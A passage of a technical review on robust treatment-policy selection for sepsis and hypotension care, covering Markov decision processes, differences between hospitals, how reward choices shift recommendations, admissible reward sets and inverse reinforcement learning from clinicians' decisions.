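# Robust policy selection under reward uncertainty and differences between hospitals in clinical decision models

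## Treatment as a sequence of decisions, and how hospitals differ

A sequential clinical decision model recommends treatment at repeated points in an illness and accounts for how each choice affects later ones. Researchers have built such models for intensive care, cancer, diabetes, epilepsy and other conditions. Every model needs a scale that rates outcomes against each other and a description of how patients respond to treatment, and nobody knows either exactly. Robust policy selection means choosing a treatment rule that does acceptably across all plausible versions of these inputs, instead of the rule that does best under a single guess. Using a rule built on another hospital's records is also difficult, because patients, equipment and habits of care differ between hospitals.

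Much of the research is on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure also drops dangerously. Clinicians treat this with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and must repeatedly decide the dose of each. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs, and sudden changes in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart's rhythm. Survival, the outcome that matters most, may become clear only days after the decisions that affected it.

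### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built a complete MDP for sepsis from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They meant it for testing algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it, but it shows how every part of an MDP is built.

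A state *s* summarises the patient at one moment. Choudhary and colleagues divided each patient's course into four-hour blocks and used a clustering algorithm to group similar blocks, which gave 716 states, including added states for survival, death and the end of the episode. An action *a* is a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose for the next block, each with five levels, making 25 combinations. The transition probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that a patient in state *s* who receives *a* is next in state *s′*. Together, these probabilities are called the dynamics. Each is estimated from counts. If clinicians gave a combination 40 times in a state, and 10 of those patients then moved to a particular worse state, the estimate is 0.25. A combination given fewer than 20 times in a state does not get its own estimate.

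The reward *r* is 1 when a patient survives and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. Choudhary and colleagues set it to 1, so survival counts the same however long it takes. They otherwise largely followed the AI Clinician, the sepsis model that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, which used +100 for survival, −100 for death and a discount factor of 0.99. Later papers keep parts of this setup. *medR* (2026) uses the same five-by-five grid of doses for 7,501 patients from a newer edition of the Boston database, and *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) keeps the 25 actions but replaces the list of states with a continuous summary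 of the patient.

The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the current state and action alone determine the chances of the next state. This is a large assumption when a sick person's condition is summarized every four hours, and the choice of summary matters. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, clustered sepsis patients into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting models recommended the same treatment as the first run only about 26% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues built 30 versions of their model in a similar way and found no significant differences in the models' properties. Both findings can hold, since two treatment rules may disagree on most doses and still lead to similar survival.

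Such a rule is a policy, written π, which gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, for each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards along one patient's course. Because courses vary by chance, a policy is judged by its expected return, J(π). With the rewards of ICU-Sepsis, J(π) is the probability that a patient survives. It is 0.78 for the policy estimated from the clinicians' own decisions and 0.88 for the best policy in the model. A policy that picks doses at random also scores 0.78, because the model treats any dose used less often than the threshold as an average of the commonly used ones, so even random choices amount to reasonable care. For the same reason, the 0.88 applies only within the model and is not evidence that ten more patients in a hundred would live in practice.

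### Occupancy, and why the two unknowns behave differently

There is a second way to write the expected return, and most methods for uncertain rewards rest on it. The occupancy measure μ(*s*, *a*) is the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits a state-action pair:

μ(*s*, *a*) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*)

The expected return adds up, block by block, the discounted chance of being at each pair times the reward there. Nothing changes if one gathers all the blocks that belong to the same pair first. The result is

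J(π) = Σ μ(*s*, *a*) × *r*(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. (If the reward depends on the next state, as in ICU-Sepsis, *r*(*s*, *a*) is its average over the next states.) Once the policy and the dynamics are fixed, μ is a fixed list of numbers and the expected return is linear in the reward. An analyst who wants to know how a policy fares under a different view of what matters need only multiply the same list by new rewards. If two clinicians hold different reward functions, the policy's return under the average of the two is the average of its two returns.

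Grand-Clément (2026) derives this identity in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* and adds that a policy can produce a given occupancy measure exactly when the measure satisfies a set of balance equations. These equations require the discounted time spent in a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted inflow from other states. Because they are linear, finding the best policy for a known reward is a linear programme, a standard and tractable optimisation problem.

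The expected return is linear in the rewards but generally not in the transition probabilities. For example, a hypothetical patient in shock might incur a penalty of 1 (a reward of −1) for every four-hour block that the shock lasts, with no discounting. If the chance of still being in shock after each block is *q*, the expected total penalty is 1/(1 − *q*). Doubling the penalty per block doubles the total, whatever *q* is. But raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the total from 2 to 4, and a further increase of half that size, to 0.875, raises it to 8. Small errors about how patients respond accumulate over repeated decisions, and in longer problems the return contains products of transition probabilities from successive states. The balance equations also contain the transition probabilities, so changing the dynamics changes which occupancy measures are possible. Uncertainty about how patients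 respond therefore needs different and usually harder mathematics than uncertainty about what to value.

### Learning from past records

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that computes policies, first succeeded in games and simulators, where a program can try millions of actions and observe the results. Researchers cannot experiment with vasopressor doses on patients this way, so they work from past records. The treatment practice that produced those records is called the behaviour policy, written *b*. It can be estimated as the share of times that clinicians chose each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same choices to infer a reward function.

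Records of this kind contain few examples of the treatments a new policy would choose when it departs from usual practice. Gottesman and colleagues found that policies learned from sepsis data tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Because almost none had gone untreated, the data contained no evidence against leaving them untreated.

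Off-policy evaluation estimates the expected return of a new policy π from data recorded under the behaviour policy *b*. Its basic form, importance sampling, weights each patient's outcome by the product of π(*a* | *s*)/*b*(*a* | *s*) over all decisions, so a patient whose three treatments were each twice as likely under the new policy counts eight times. If the new policy always prescribes one particular dose, a single mismatch reduces the weight to zero, and after as many as 20 decisions few patients still contribute to the estimate. Another approach is to fit a model of the dynamics and compute the return inside it. The resulting estimates are steadier, but Gottesman and colleagues found them far too high. On their scale a value of about 50 already meant that no patient died, and a model-based estimate reached 70. Both approaches also assume that the record contains everything that influenced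 both treatment and outcome. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) therefore treats agreement between estimators as a useful check that does not test their shared assumptions.

### Four ways in which hospitals differ

Even models that only make predictions, without recommending treatment, often fail at new sites. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common experience in which a model does worse at a second site, recovers once its builders add that site's data, and then performs almost at random at a third. They define a site as a place and a time, so the same hospital some years later counts as a new one. Differences between sites can enter the MDP at four points.

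One difference is case mix, the kinds of patients who arrive. Among the sepsis admissions that Komorowski and colleagues studied, 30.8% of those in Boston had a cardiovascular primary diagnosis, compared with 14.2% in 128 other American intensive care units. Case mix can also change at one hospital within weeks. *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the arrival of COVID patients, who had fevers but not bacterial sepsis, raised one hospital's daily sepsis alerts by 43% while true cases fell. The hospital then withdrew the algorithm. Grand-Clément proves that every finite, discounted MDP has a policy that is optimal from all starting states, so a change in case mix alone should alter that policy's average return but leave it optimal. This assumes that the model's dynamics are correct for every state, including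 those that were rare at the first hospital, and that its states omit nothing relevant.

When the model's states leave out something that affects how patients respond to treatment, a difference in case mix between hospitals becomes a difference in dynamics, and the same dose in the same recorded state leads to different results. *Individualized resuscitation strategy for septic shock formalized by finite mixture modeling* sorted septic shock patients into classes and found that more fluid was associated with a lower risk of death in one class (a hazard ratio of 0.81) and a higher risk in another. If two hospitals have different shares of these classes and the model's states do not tell them apart, their transition probabilities for "more fluid" will differ, and more fluid may improve outcomes at one hospital but worsen them at the other. The finding is observational, and part of it may reflect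 which patients clinicians chose to give fluid to.

Hospitals also differ in how they measure and record data. Lasko and colleagues note that hospitals may use different standard codes for equivalent laboratory tests, and that results can appear in different units even within one dataset. Missing entries are worse for a treatment model, because an unrecorded dose looks like a decision to give nothing. Komorowski and colleagues excluded 331 of 459 intensive care units from their test data because fluids or vasopressors appeared in the records too rarely. The remaining units had no data on 90-day survival, which had defined the reward in Boston, so the reward had to be based on death in hospital instead.

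Finally, hospitals differ in treatment practice, which is the behaviour policy in these models. *Hospital and Clinician Practice Variation in Cardiac Surgery* compared eight hospitals and 198 clinicians, and attributed 44.5% of the variation in vasopressor use during operations to the hospital and 11.7% to the individual clinician. The hospital figure is imprecise because there were only eight hospitals (its confidence interval runs from 11.7% to 63.5%), and findings from surgery may not apply to sepsis. But Hjortrup, Haase and colleagues (2016), in *Associations of Hospital and Patient Characteristics with Fluid Resuscitation Volumes*, point out that recommendations on continued fluid in sepsis are vague enough to allow practice to diverge there too. Practice determines which doses can be evaluated from the records. It also affects the dynamics, since care outside the model's 25 actions,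 such as antibiotics, changes how patients move between states.

The four kinds of shift are hard to tell apart in data. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that different kinds occur together more often than not. It gives the example of a predictor whose distribution differs between datasets, either because staff measured it differently or because the patients were sicker.

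A policy faces all of these problems, and it also changes which states patients reach. A mortality score that nobody acts on doesn't affect the patient's course, so it only needs to be accurate for the patients who arrive. For Zhao, the central difference is that the model behind a policy has to be accurate on the states patients reach after the policy has changed their treatment. Under the AI Clinician's recommendations, for example, patients in the test units would have received vasopressors 30% of the time, but they actually received them 17% of the time. At a new hospital, the relevant occupancy measure depends on both the new policy and that hospital's dynamics, and neither the original hospital nor the new one has records of that combination.

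A treatment protocol is effectively a policy, and a benefit reported at one hospital may not be confirmed at others. Early goal-directed therapy, for example, set targets for fluids and then for vasopressors in septic shock. A small randomised trial at a single centre reported that it reduced mortality by 16 percentage points. According to *Fluids or vasopressors for the initial resuscitation of septic shock*, three large trials and a pooled analysis of 3,723 patients in 138 centres did not confirm any reduction. The reason for the difference is unknown. Patients in the later trials may have been less ill at the start, but this is hard to judge because the key measurement was taken at a different point in those trials. The first result may also have been due to chance, since the trial was small.

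### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on treatment policies often call a method safe, and they mean at least three things by it.

In work on robust optimisation, a policy is safe if its expected return is at least a stated value under every plausible combination of rewards and dynamics. This guarantee holds only if the true reward and dynamics are among those considered. A worst case that leaves out the shift a hospital actually meets gives, in Zhao's words, "false comfort". The guaranteed value may also be low. If the plausible models put survival under a policy between 0.70 and 0.90, the guaranteed 0.70 is below the 0.78 estimated for clinicians in ICU-Sepsis, although the clinicians' figure would also vary from model to model.

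A different guarantee is that the policy does no worse than current clinicians, J(π) ≥ J(*b*), with high statistical confidence. Komorowski and colleagues sought this kind of "statistical safety" when they selected, from 500 candidate models, the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its value. This guarantee is only as reliable as the off-policy evaluation behind it. It also compares the policy only with the clinicians in the data, and clinicians at another hospital may perform better.

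In the sense closest to ordinary speech, a safe policy is one that rarely causes a specified harm, such as an arrhythmia after an abrupt change in vasopressor dose. This requirement is set separately from the reward, as a limit on the expected number of such events or on their probability. Zhao warns that a limit on the average may be too weak when a rare event is severe. Zhao also warns that if an absolute prohibition is written as a large negative reward, the optimisation can violate it in exchange for benefits elsewhere.

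A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. In the ICU-Sepsis model, the random policy matches the clinicians' expected return, but it would change the vasopressor dose haphazardly every four hours.

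## How the choice of reward changes the recommended treatment

ICU-Sepsis rewards only survival. Many clinical studies instead use hand-written rewards that add terms for organ failure, blood pressure or predicted risk, because survival is observed too late to show which of a patient's many doses mattered. Each added term changes what the computed policy is optimal for. The effect on the recommended treatments varies between studies, from hardly any change to a large one.

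### What hand-written rewards leave out

A terminal mortality reward is a fixed positive amount if the patient survives, an equal negative amount if the patient dies, and zero at every earlier step. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such rewards as simpler and less prone to misspecification than the alternatives. But because each patient provides only one signal, algorithms need more data, and estimates of a policy's value become more variable. The reward is also the same for a patient who leaves hospital dependent on dialysis as for one who recovers fully, and optimising it favours even the smallest gain in survival, however much treatment that requires. Discounting can also reward a policy for postponing a death it cannot prevent. In the AI Clinician, for example, it reduces the penalty for a death three days (18 four-hour blocks) after the start from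 100 to about 83.

A common approach is to reward improvement in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4, and in lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version from earlier studies as its baseline. This baseline reward penalises the number of affected organs, any rise in SOFA and any rise in lactate at each step, and adds a final term for survival. The organ count passes through the hyperbolic tangent, which flattens out near 1. One affected organ gives 0.76, two give 0.96 and six give almost exactly 1, so the penalty for two affected organs is almost the same as for six.

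SOFA also depends on treatment. Its cardiovascular part gives 1 point for low blood pressure without vasopressors but 3 or 4 points for treatment with norepinephrine, the usual vasopressor. Stopping the drug can therefore lower the score while the patient gets worse. According to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Raghu and colleagues used a SOFA-based reward and obtained a policy that gave severely ill patients lower doses of both vasopressors and fluids. The scoring rule may have contributed, although Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar pattern and attributed it to the small number of untreated patients in the records.

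Rewards based on vital signs have a different weakness, because their penalties can add up to more than the penalty for death. Tan and colleagues tested a reward built on the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), which combines breathing rate, blood pressure, consciousness and other bedside measurements into a score of up to 20. The penalty is the score divided by 20 for each four-hour block, 1 for death and 0 for survival. A patient with a score of 8 receives a penalty of 0.4 per block, so three such blocks followed by recovery add up to 1.2, more than the penalty for immediate death. A policy could therefore score better by letting a very sick patient die sooner than by saving the patient. The blood-pressure reward in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) has the same structure, with a penalty between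 0 and 1 at each step and a penalty of 1 for death. It also omits any harm from the drugs that raise blood pressure.

Some studies reward a fall in predicted mortality. In the baseline of Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, a model predicts the probability *f* that the patient dies within 30 days, and the reward for each hour is the drop in its log-odds:

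*r* = log[*f*/(1 − *f*)] − log[*f′*/(1 − *f′*)],

where *f′* is the prediction one hour later. The logarithm has a consequence that clinicians might not accept. Cutting a patient's risk from 50% to 20% divides the odds by four, and so does cutting it from 2% to about 0.5%. Both earn the same reward, although the first change prevents 30 deaths per hundred patients and the second about 1.5. Without discounting, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the return is simply the log-odds at the start minus the log-odds at the end. Everything then rests on a prediction model that learned from patients under clinicians' care. As *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* points out, the risk of death in the same recorded condition may differ under a new policy.

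Weighted mixtures are meant to cover several omissions at once. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, for example, builds seven reward functions from different weighted combinations of six indicators, which come from three sets of diagnostic criteria for sepsis. The weights set how much a gain in one outcome counts against a loss in another, and they matter most where the outcomes conflict. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) notes that preventing further organ damage and preventing death may conflict for some patients. Each term in a mixture can also introduce a new loophole. Zhao's example is length of stay, which can reward premature discharge.

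### How far the recommendations move

Zhang and colleagues compared three rewards on 15,653 intensive-care stays with hypotension (low blood pressure) from MIMIC-III. They reduced the treatment decision to four options: nothing, fluids, vasopressors, or both. They looked for situations in which clinicians had treated similar patients differently, and grouped these into 19 "decision regions". The policy could choose among treatments that enough similar patients had received in these regions, and followed usual practice everywhere else. The first reward was survival at 30 days, the second was a penalty at each step equal to the observed death rate for that region and treatment, and the third was the blood-pressure reward.

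Zhang and colleagues described the three resulting policies as "slightly different but largely similar". Vasopressors, with or without fluids, were the clinicians' most common choice in 10 of the 19 regions, and the learned policies recommended them in 7 or 8. The exceptions follow from what the rewards omit. In a region with borderline low pressure and otherwise unworrying measurements, the blood-pressure policy recommended vasopressors, as clinicians tended to, while the two policies based on mortality recommended no treatment. In the two regions with the most severe hypotension, the blood-pressure policy and a policy trained to reduce mortality both recommended no treatment, though clinicians were divided. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients were so ill that treatment made little difference. Another possible reason, at least for the blood-pressure reward, is that penalties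 accumulate, so a quick death incurs a smaller total penalty than a long period of low pressure.

Lu and colleagues got a much less stable result with 7,956 sepsis patients from the same database. They used deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the return of each action, and changed one element of a baseline at a time: the reward, the length of the time steps, whether the state included past treatment, the network that summarised each patient's history, and the random seed for training. The alternative rewards combined survival time with the SOFA score, a measure of organ dysfunction, at the end of the stay. A constant C set the balance: only survival time matters if C is large, but final organ function also matters a great deal among patients who live for more than a year if C is small. The learned policies were sensitive to all five elements, and some of the resulting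 changes had no clear physiological explanation.

Training runs with the same reward but different random numbers can recommend different doses, so part of the difference between runs with different rewards may be noise. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because their MDP was small enough to solve exactly. Their policies also had less room to differ, with four treatments instead of 25 and no choice of treatment outside the 19 regions. Their rewards were more similar too, since all three include death in some form over a similar horizon, while those of Lu and colleagues ranged from the next hour's predicted risk to survival beyond a year.

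The number of decisions also matters. Suppose that two rewards differ by at most ε at each step and that a patient's course has at most *T* steps. Each policy's expected return then differs by at most *T*ε between the two rewards, so a policy that leads all others by more than 2*T*ε under one reward stays best under the other. Lu and colleagues used hourly steps over 72 hours. Zhang and colleagues merged each continuous stay in a region into a single decision, which reduces *T*, so a smaller lead is enough to guarantee that a policy stays best. When two treatments have nearly equal value, a tiny change in the reward can reverse the recommendation, but the reversal then has little effect on the expected return.

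Agreement under three rewards in one restricted model is therefore weak evidence of agreement in general. Tan and colleagues, citing a 2024 critique by Luo and colleagues and other work, write that hand-made intermediate rewards often produce inconsistent policies. Zhao recommends making sensitivity to the reward a primary analysis. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward produce qualitatively different policies, the study has found a specification problem and has no basis for declaring one policy the best.

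### Admissible rewards

One response is to discard rewards that the records cannot support. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, use two tests to define an admissible set, which is a kind of reward set (a collection of reward functions regarded as plausible). They write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the patient's state, *r*(*s*) = *w* · φ(*s*), and scale the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. The value of a policy is then *w* · μ, where μ now lists the expected discounted total of each feature. Like the occupancy measure, μ depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the weights.

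For each candidate *w*, the procedure computes a policy that does well under that reward and estimates its μ from the records by importance sampling. The first test, consistency, compares the policy's value with the value of the clinicians' behaviour policy under the same weights:

(*w* · μ_b)/(1 + ε) ≤ *w* · μ ≤ (*w* · μ_b)/(1 − ε),

for a tolerance ε between 0 and 1. If ε is 0.25 and the clinicians' value is positive, the new policy's value must lie between 0.8 and 1.33 times theirs. The upper limit may look odd, since it rejects rewards under which the policy seems far better than current care. Prasad and colleagues reason that such a departure more likely means that the designer left something out than that clinicians were badly wrong. If they have reason to think that the recorded practice was seriously biased, they can raise ε.

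The second test, evaluability, requires a reliable estimate of the policy's value. From *N* patient records, Prasad and colleagues compute a lower bound on that value that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is the average estimate minus two terms, one for the spread between patients and one equal to 7*b* ln(2/δ)/(3(*N* − 1)), where *b* is the largest achievable value. A reward passes if the bound is at least (1 − Δ) times the estimate, which is 80% of the estimate when Δ = 0.2. A reward that leads to treatments rarely seen in the data tends to fail, because a few heavily weighted patients then determine the result.

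The admissible set contains the weights that pass both tests. If a clinician's proposed reward falls outside it, the method finds the nearest admissible weights. The tests can give different results where clinicians vary widely, because the records may then support a reliable evaluation of policies far from average practice. In a simulated two-dimensional map, where the true reward gave equal weight to both coordinates, a loose consistency threshold admitted half the candidate weights and a tight one admitted only the true pair. Prasad and colleagues also applied the method to weaning patients from mechanical ventilators, using a reward that combined several clinical objectives.

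Passing both tests is not evidence that a reward reflects what patients need. The first test compares returns, not doses, so a policy can pass while treating patients quite differently. If usual care is poor, the tests can also exclude the rewards that would reveal the problem. Because both tests use recorded practice, the set of admissible rewards may differ between hospitals.

### Rewards from discharge summaries

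Hospital records also contain judgements about how well patients did. Tan and colleagues' method, Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), learns a reward from the discharge summaries that doctors write at the end of a hospital stay, rather than from treatment decisions. It uses GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, to score each summary from 1, for death after a rapid and possibly modifiable decline, to 5, for survival with good recovery. The model also rates how much information the summary contains about sepsis treatment. On 150 summaries, the model's scores matched those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians' scores matched each other, with weighted kappa values of 0.91 and 0.92 respectively (1 means perfect agreement).

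The method then pairs patients with different scores and trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state and dose. It assumes that the probability of patient *i* having a better course than patient *j* is exp(*R*ᵢ)/(exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ)), where *R* is the sum of rewards over a patient's record. Pairs count more when their scores differ widely and both patients' summaries are informative, and the training pushes the reward totals in these pairs further apart.

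In 25,370 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital, the learned reward correlated more strongly with days free of organ support than a mortality-only reward did (0.48 against 0.38), but less strongly with death (−0.57 against −0.64). Tan and colleagues then used the same algorithm to train one policy on each reward and measured how far clinicians' doses were from each policy's recommendations. They estimated how outcomes changed with each standard-deviation increase in this gap, adjusting for age, initial severity and other factors.

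They repeated the analysis on 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, 22% of whom died, compared with 15% in Boston. They fitted a version of the reward using the variables that both databases contain and applied it to Amsterdam without further training, but they trained new policies on the Amsterdam records. The table gives the change in the log-odds of death and in days free of organ support (out of seven) for each standard deviation of disagreement.

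| Reward used to train the policy | Boston: death | Boston: support-free days | Amsterdam: death | Amsterdam: support-free days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries (CN-PR) | 0.48 | −0.84 | 0.54 | −0.59 |
| Mortality only | 0.50 | −0.62 | 0.58 | −0.52 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.50 | −0.64 | 0.60 | −0.47 |
| NEWS2 | 0.31 | −0.49 | 0.31 | −0.34 |
| None (random doses) | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

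Disagreement with the CN-PR policy was associated with about as many deaths as disagreement with the mortality-based policy, and with fewer support-free days. The policies ranked in nearly the same order on support-free days at both hospitals. Tan and colleagues interpret this to mean that the CN-PR policy is better aligned with recovery, but they stress that the associations are not causal.

Part of the link between disagreement with the CN-PR policy and worse outcomes has a simpler explanation. The policy favours little treatment for less severely ill patients, so disagreeing with it often means giving more drugs. Clinicians give more drugs to patients who are deteriorating, and adjusting for severity at the start does not capture that deterioration. Days on vasopressors also count as days of organ support, so a link between higher doses and fewer support-free days is partly built into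 the measure. In Amsterdam, disagreement with random doses predicted death almost as strongly as disagreement with the NEWS2 policy did, although it should not matter. A patient on the lowest or highest dose level is on average 2 levels from a random dose, compared with 1.2 for a patient on the middle level, so even this distance depends on how clinicians treated the patient. The results show that a reward learned from text can track outcomes at a second hospital, but not that patients would recover faster under its policy.

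### Bounding how far a proxy overstates the truth

An analyst can use a flawed reward and allow for how much it might overstate the true one. In *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026), Ishikawa and Tamano treat the observed reward *R* as a proxy for an unobserved true reward *R*\*. They assume a certificate *U*, a known bound on the overstatement, such that *R*\* ≥ *R* − *U* for every patient. Their method, PROWL, seeks the treatment rule with the highest guaranteed value, using *R* − *U* (or zero, if that is negative) as the reward. PROWL covers a single choice between two treatments, so it would have to be extended to handle a sequence of fluid and vasopressor doses.

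The certificate changes the ranking of treatments only if it is larger for some than for others. Suppose two treatments have proxy values of 0.80 and 0.76. If both may be overstated by 0.10, the first still ranks higher. If the first may be overstated by 0.10 but the second by only 0.02, the guaranteed values are 0.70 and 0.74, and the order reverses. Ishikawa and Tamano found the same pattern in simulations that supplied the correct certificates. PROWL performed about as well as the best standard methods when the possible overstatement did not depend on the treatment, and came closer than they did to the best achievable true value when it did and the uncertainty was large.

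Another dataset came from a trial that randomly assigned hospital patients with acute kidney injury to usual care or to an electronic alert for their doctors. The proxy reward gave weights of 0.60 to survival, 0.25 to avoiding dialysis and 0.15 to avoiding further kidney injury, all within 14 days. To allow for disagreement about values, these weights could vary by up to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 respectively, as long as they still added up to 1, and each patient received the lowest reward that any permitted weights would give. A patient who survived without dialysis but had further kidney injury scores 0.85 with the original weights and 0.80 in the worst case. A patient who died without dialysis or further kidney injury scores 0.40 with the original weights and 0.30 in the worst case.

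Choosing the worst weights separately for each patient is more pessimistic than choosing one worst set for everyone. For these two patients, the separate minima average 0.55, but they require different weights on kidney injury (0.20 for the first patient and 0.10 for the second). Any single set of weights gives an average of at least 0.60.

PROWL had the highest guaranteed value among the learned rules, at 0.904, and recommended alerts for half of the patients. Never sending an alert scored 0.905. On a measure based on the trial's main outcome, PROWL scored 0.795, the same method without certificates 0.794, and no alerts 0.797, with standard errors of 0.001 to 0.002. Certification therefore made almost no measurable difference on real data. Ishikawa and Tamano acknowledge that a valid but loose certificate makes all rules look similarly poor. A tight certificate needs evidence about the true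 reward, which is hard to get when nobody observes that reward.

### Large penalty or separate constraint

Clinicians may regard some harms as unacceptable whatever the benefit. A modeller can attach a large penalty to these harms in the reward or impose a limit on them outside it. Zhao objects to the penalty because an optimiser can still accept the harm in exchange for a benefit. Suppose that survival is worth 1, an arrhythmia has a penalty of 10, and a treatment raises the chance of survival by 6 percentage points and the chance of arrhythmia by 0.5 points. The net gain is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, so the optimiser chooses the treatment. A penalty above 12 would prevent this. At a hospital where the same treatment raises the chance of arrhythmia by only 0.1 points, the penalty would have to exceed 60.

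A very large penalty, though meant to make the policy safe, would make the policy's value nearly impossible to establish from the records. In the lower bound that Prasad and colleagues use, the second deduction is proportional to the range of possible returns. For 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.009 when returns lie between 0 and 1. If a penalty of 100 widens the range to 101, the deduction becomes 0.87, almost the entire value of a patient's survival.

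There is still a good case for penalties. The expected number of harmful events, like the expected return, is linear in the occupancy measure, so by linear programming duality any achievable limit on that number has a matching penalty. The best policy within the limit also maximises the return with that penalty, although policies that break the limit may score equally well. Ordinary algorithms can handle a penalty without modification. A penalised problem still has a solution when every available treatment carries some risk of the harm, whereas a strict limit may leave no permissible policy for the sickest patients. Many clinical rules also have exceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe patients on high levels of oxygen for whom clinicians may have withheld fluids to protect the lungs, while the learned policy recommended fluids together with vasopressors. They considered the disagreement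 worth investigating, and a ban on fluids would have hidden it.

A limit on the expected number of events can still leave some patients at high risk. A cap of 0.4% on arrhythmias, for example, is compatible with a 40% risk for one patient in a hundred. Checking the limit also requires knowing the dynamics, as does finding the matching penalty. A ban on a specific action in a specific state avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues applied this kind of ban by letting the policy choose only among treatments that clinicians commonly gave in similar cases. The resulting recommendations were well supported by data, with an effective sample size (a measure of how much of the data an estimate uses) between 705 and 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Bans suit rules without exceptions, such as not giving a drug to a patient with a known allergy to it, while penalties suit harms that clinicians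 would accept for a large enough benefit. Both work only if the model's state records the reason for avoiding the treatment, such as the allergy.

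## Methods for inferring a cost function from clinicians' decisions

Someone has to choose the weights in a hand-written reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead searches for weights under which clinicians' actual decisions were good. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the same methods infer either. These methods all rely on a condition that a reward must meet to explain the recorded decisions, and many different rewards meet it.

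### The rewards that fit an expert

The literature calls the observed decision-maker the expert. As before, let the reward be a weighted sum of features, *w* · φ(*s*, *a*), so that a policy's expected return is *w* · μ(π), where μ(π) lists its expected discounted feature totals. With μ_E for the expert's own totals, lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the basic condition as

*w* · μ_E ≥ *w* · μ(π) for every policy π.

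Under such weights, no other policy earns more than the expert. Real clinicians are not perfect optimisers, and analysts must estimate μ_E from a limited number of patients, so it makes sense to allow a shortfall ε:

*w* · μ_E ≥ *w* · μ − ε for every achievable μ.

The weights that satisfy all these inequalities form the ε-consistent reward set. If the return is the probability of survival and ε is 0.02, the expert may fall up to two percentage points short of the best policy.

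This set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. For a fixed μ, the expert's shortfall, *w* · μ − *w* · μ_E, is linear in *w*, so if it is at most ε under two weight vectors, it is also at most ε under any weighted average of them. This holds for every μ. We only need to check the policies that always give the same treatment in the same state, because every other achievable μ is a weighted average of theirs. There are finitely many such policies, so the set has flat sides and, once the weights are bounded, finitely many corners. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) uses the corners of a set of this kind to find the reward that is worst for a given policy.

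Finite can still mean enormous. A model with 716 states and 25 doses has 25⁷¹⁶ such policies. Inverse optimisation, a branch of operations research that recovers objectives from decisions, offers a more compact form. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, introduce a value *v*(*s*) for each state and require

*v*(*s*) ≥ *r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*) for every *s* and *a*,

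with equality when *a* is the expert's choice in *s*. That makes one inequality per state-action pair, or 17,900 in this case. Because the analyst treats the transition probabilities as known, all of them are linear in *r* and *v*. This version is stricter in one respect. It requires the expert's choice to be the best one in every state, including states that patients rarely reach, whereas the condition on μ_E judges the expert only on average over the patients who arrive.

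### One choice between two doses

A hypothetical example shows how much a single decision reveals. A clinician must choose between a high and a low vasopressor dose for a patient in shock. With the high dose, the chance of survival is 0.70 and the chance of an arrhythmia is 0.20. With the low dose, these are 0.64 and 0.08. The reward gives weight *w* to survival and −(1 − *w*) to an arrhythmia, with *w* between 0 and 1. The high dose therefore has an advantage of

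0.06*w* − 0.12(1 − *w*) = 0.18*w* − 0.12.

If the clinician chooses the high dose and ε is 0, *w* must be at least 2/3, which means that survival counts at least twice as much as avoiding an arrhythmia. Every higher value is also possible, including *w* = 1, under which arrhythmias do not matter.

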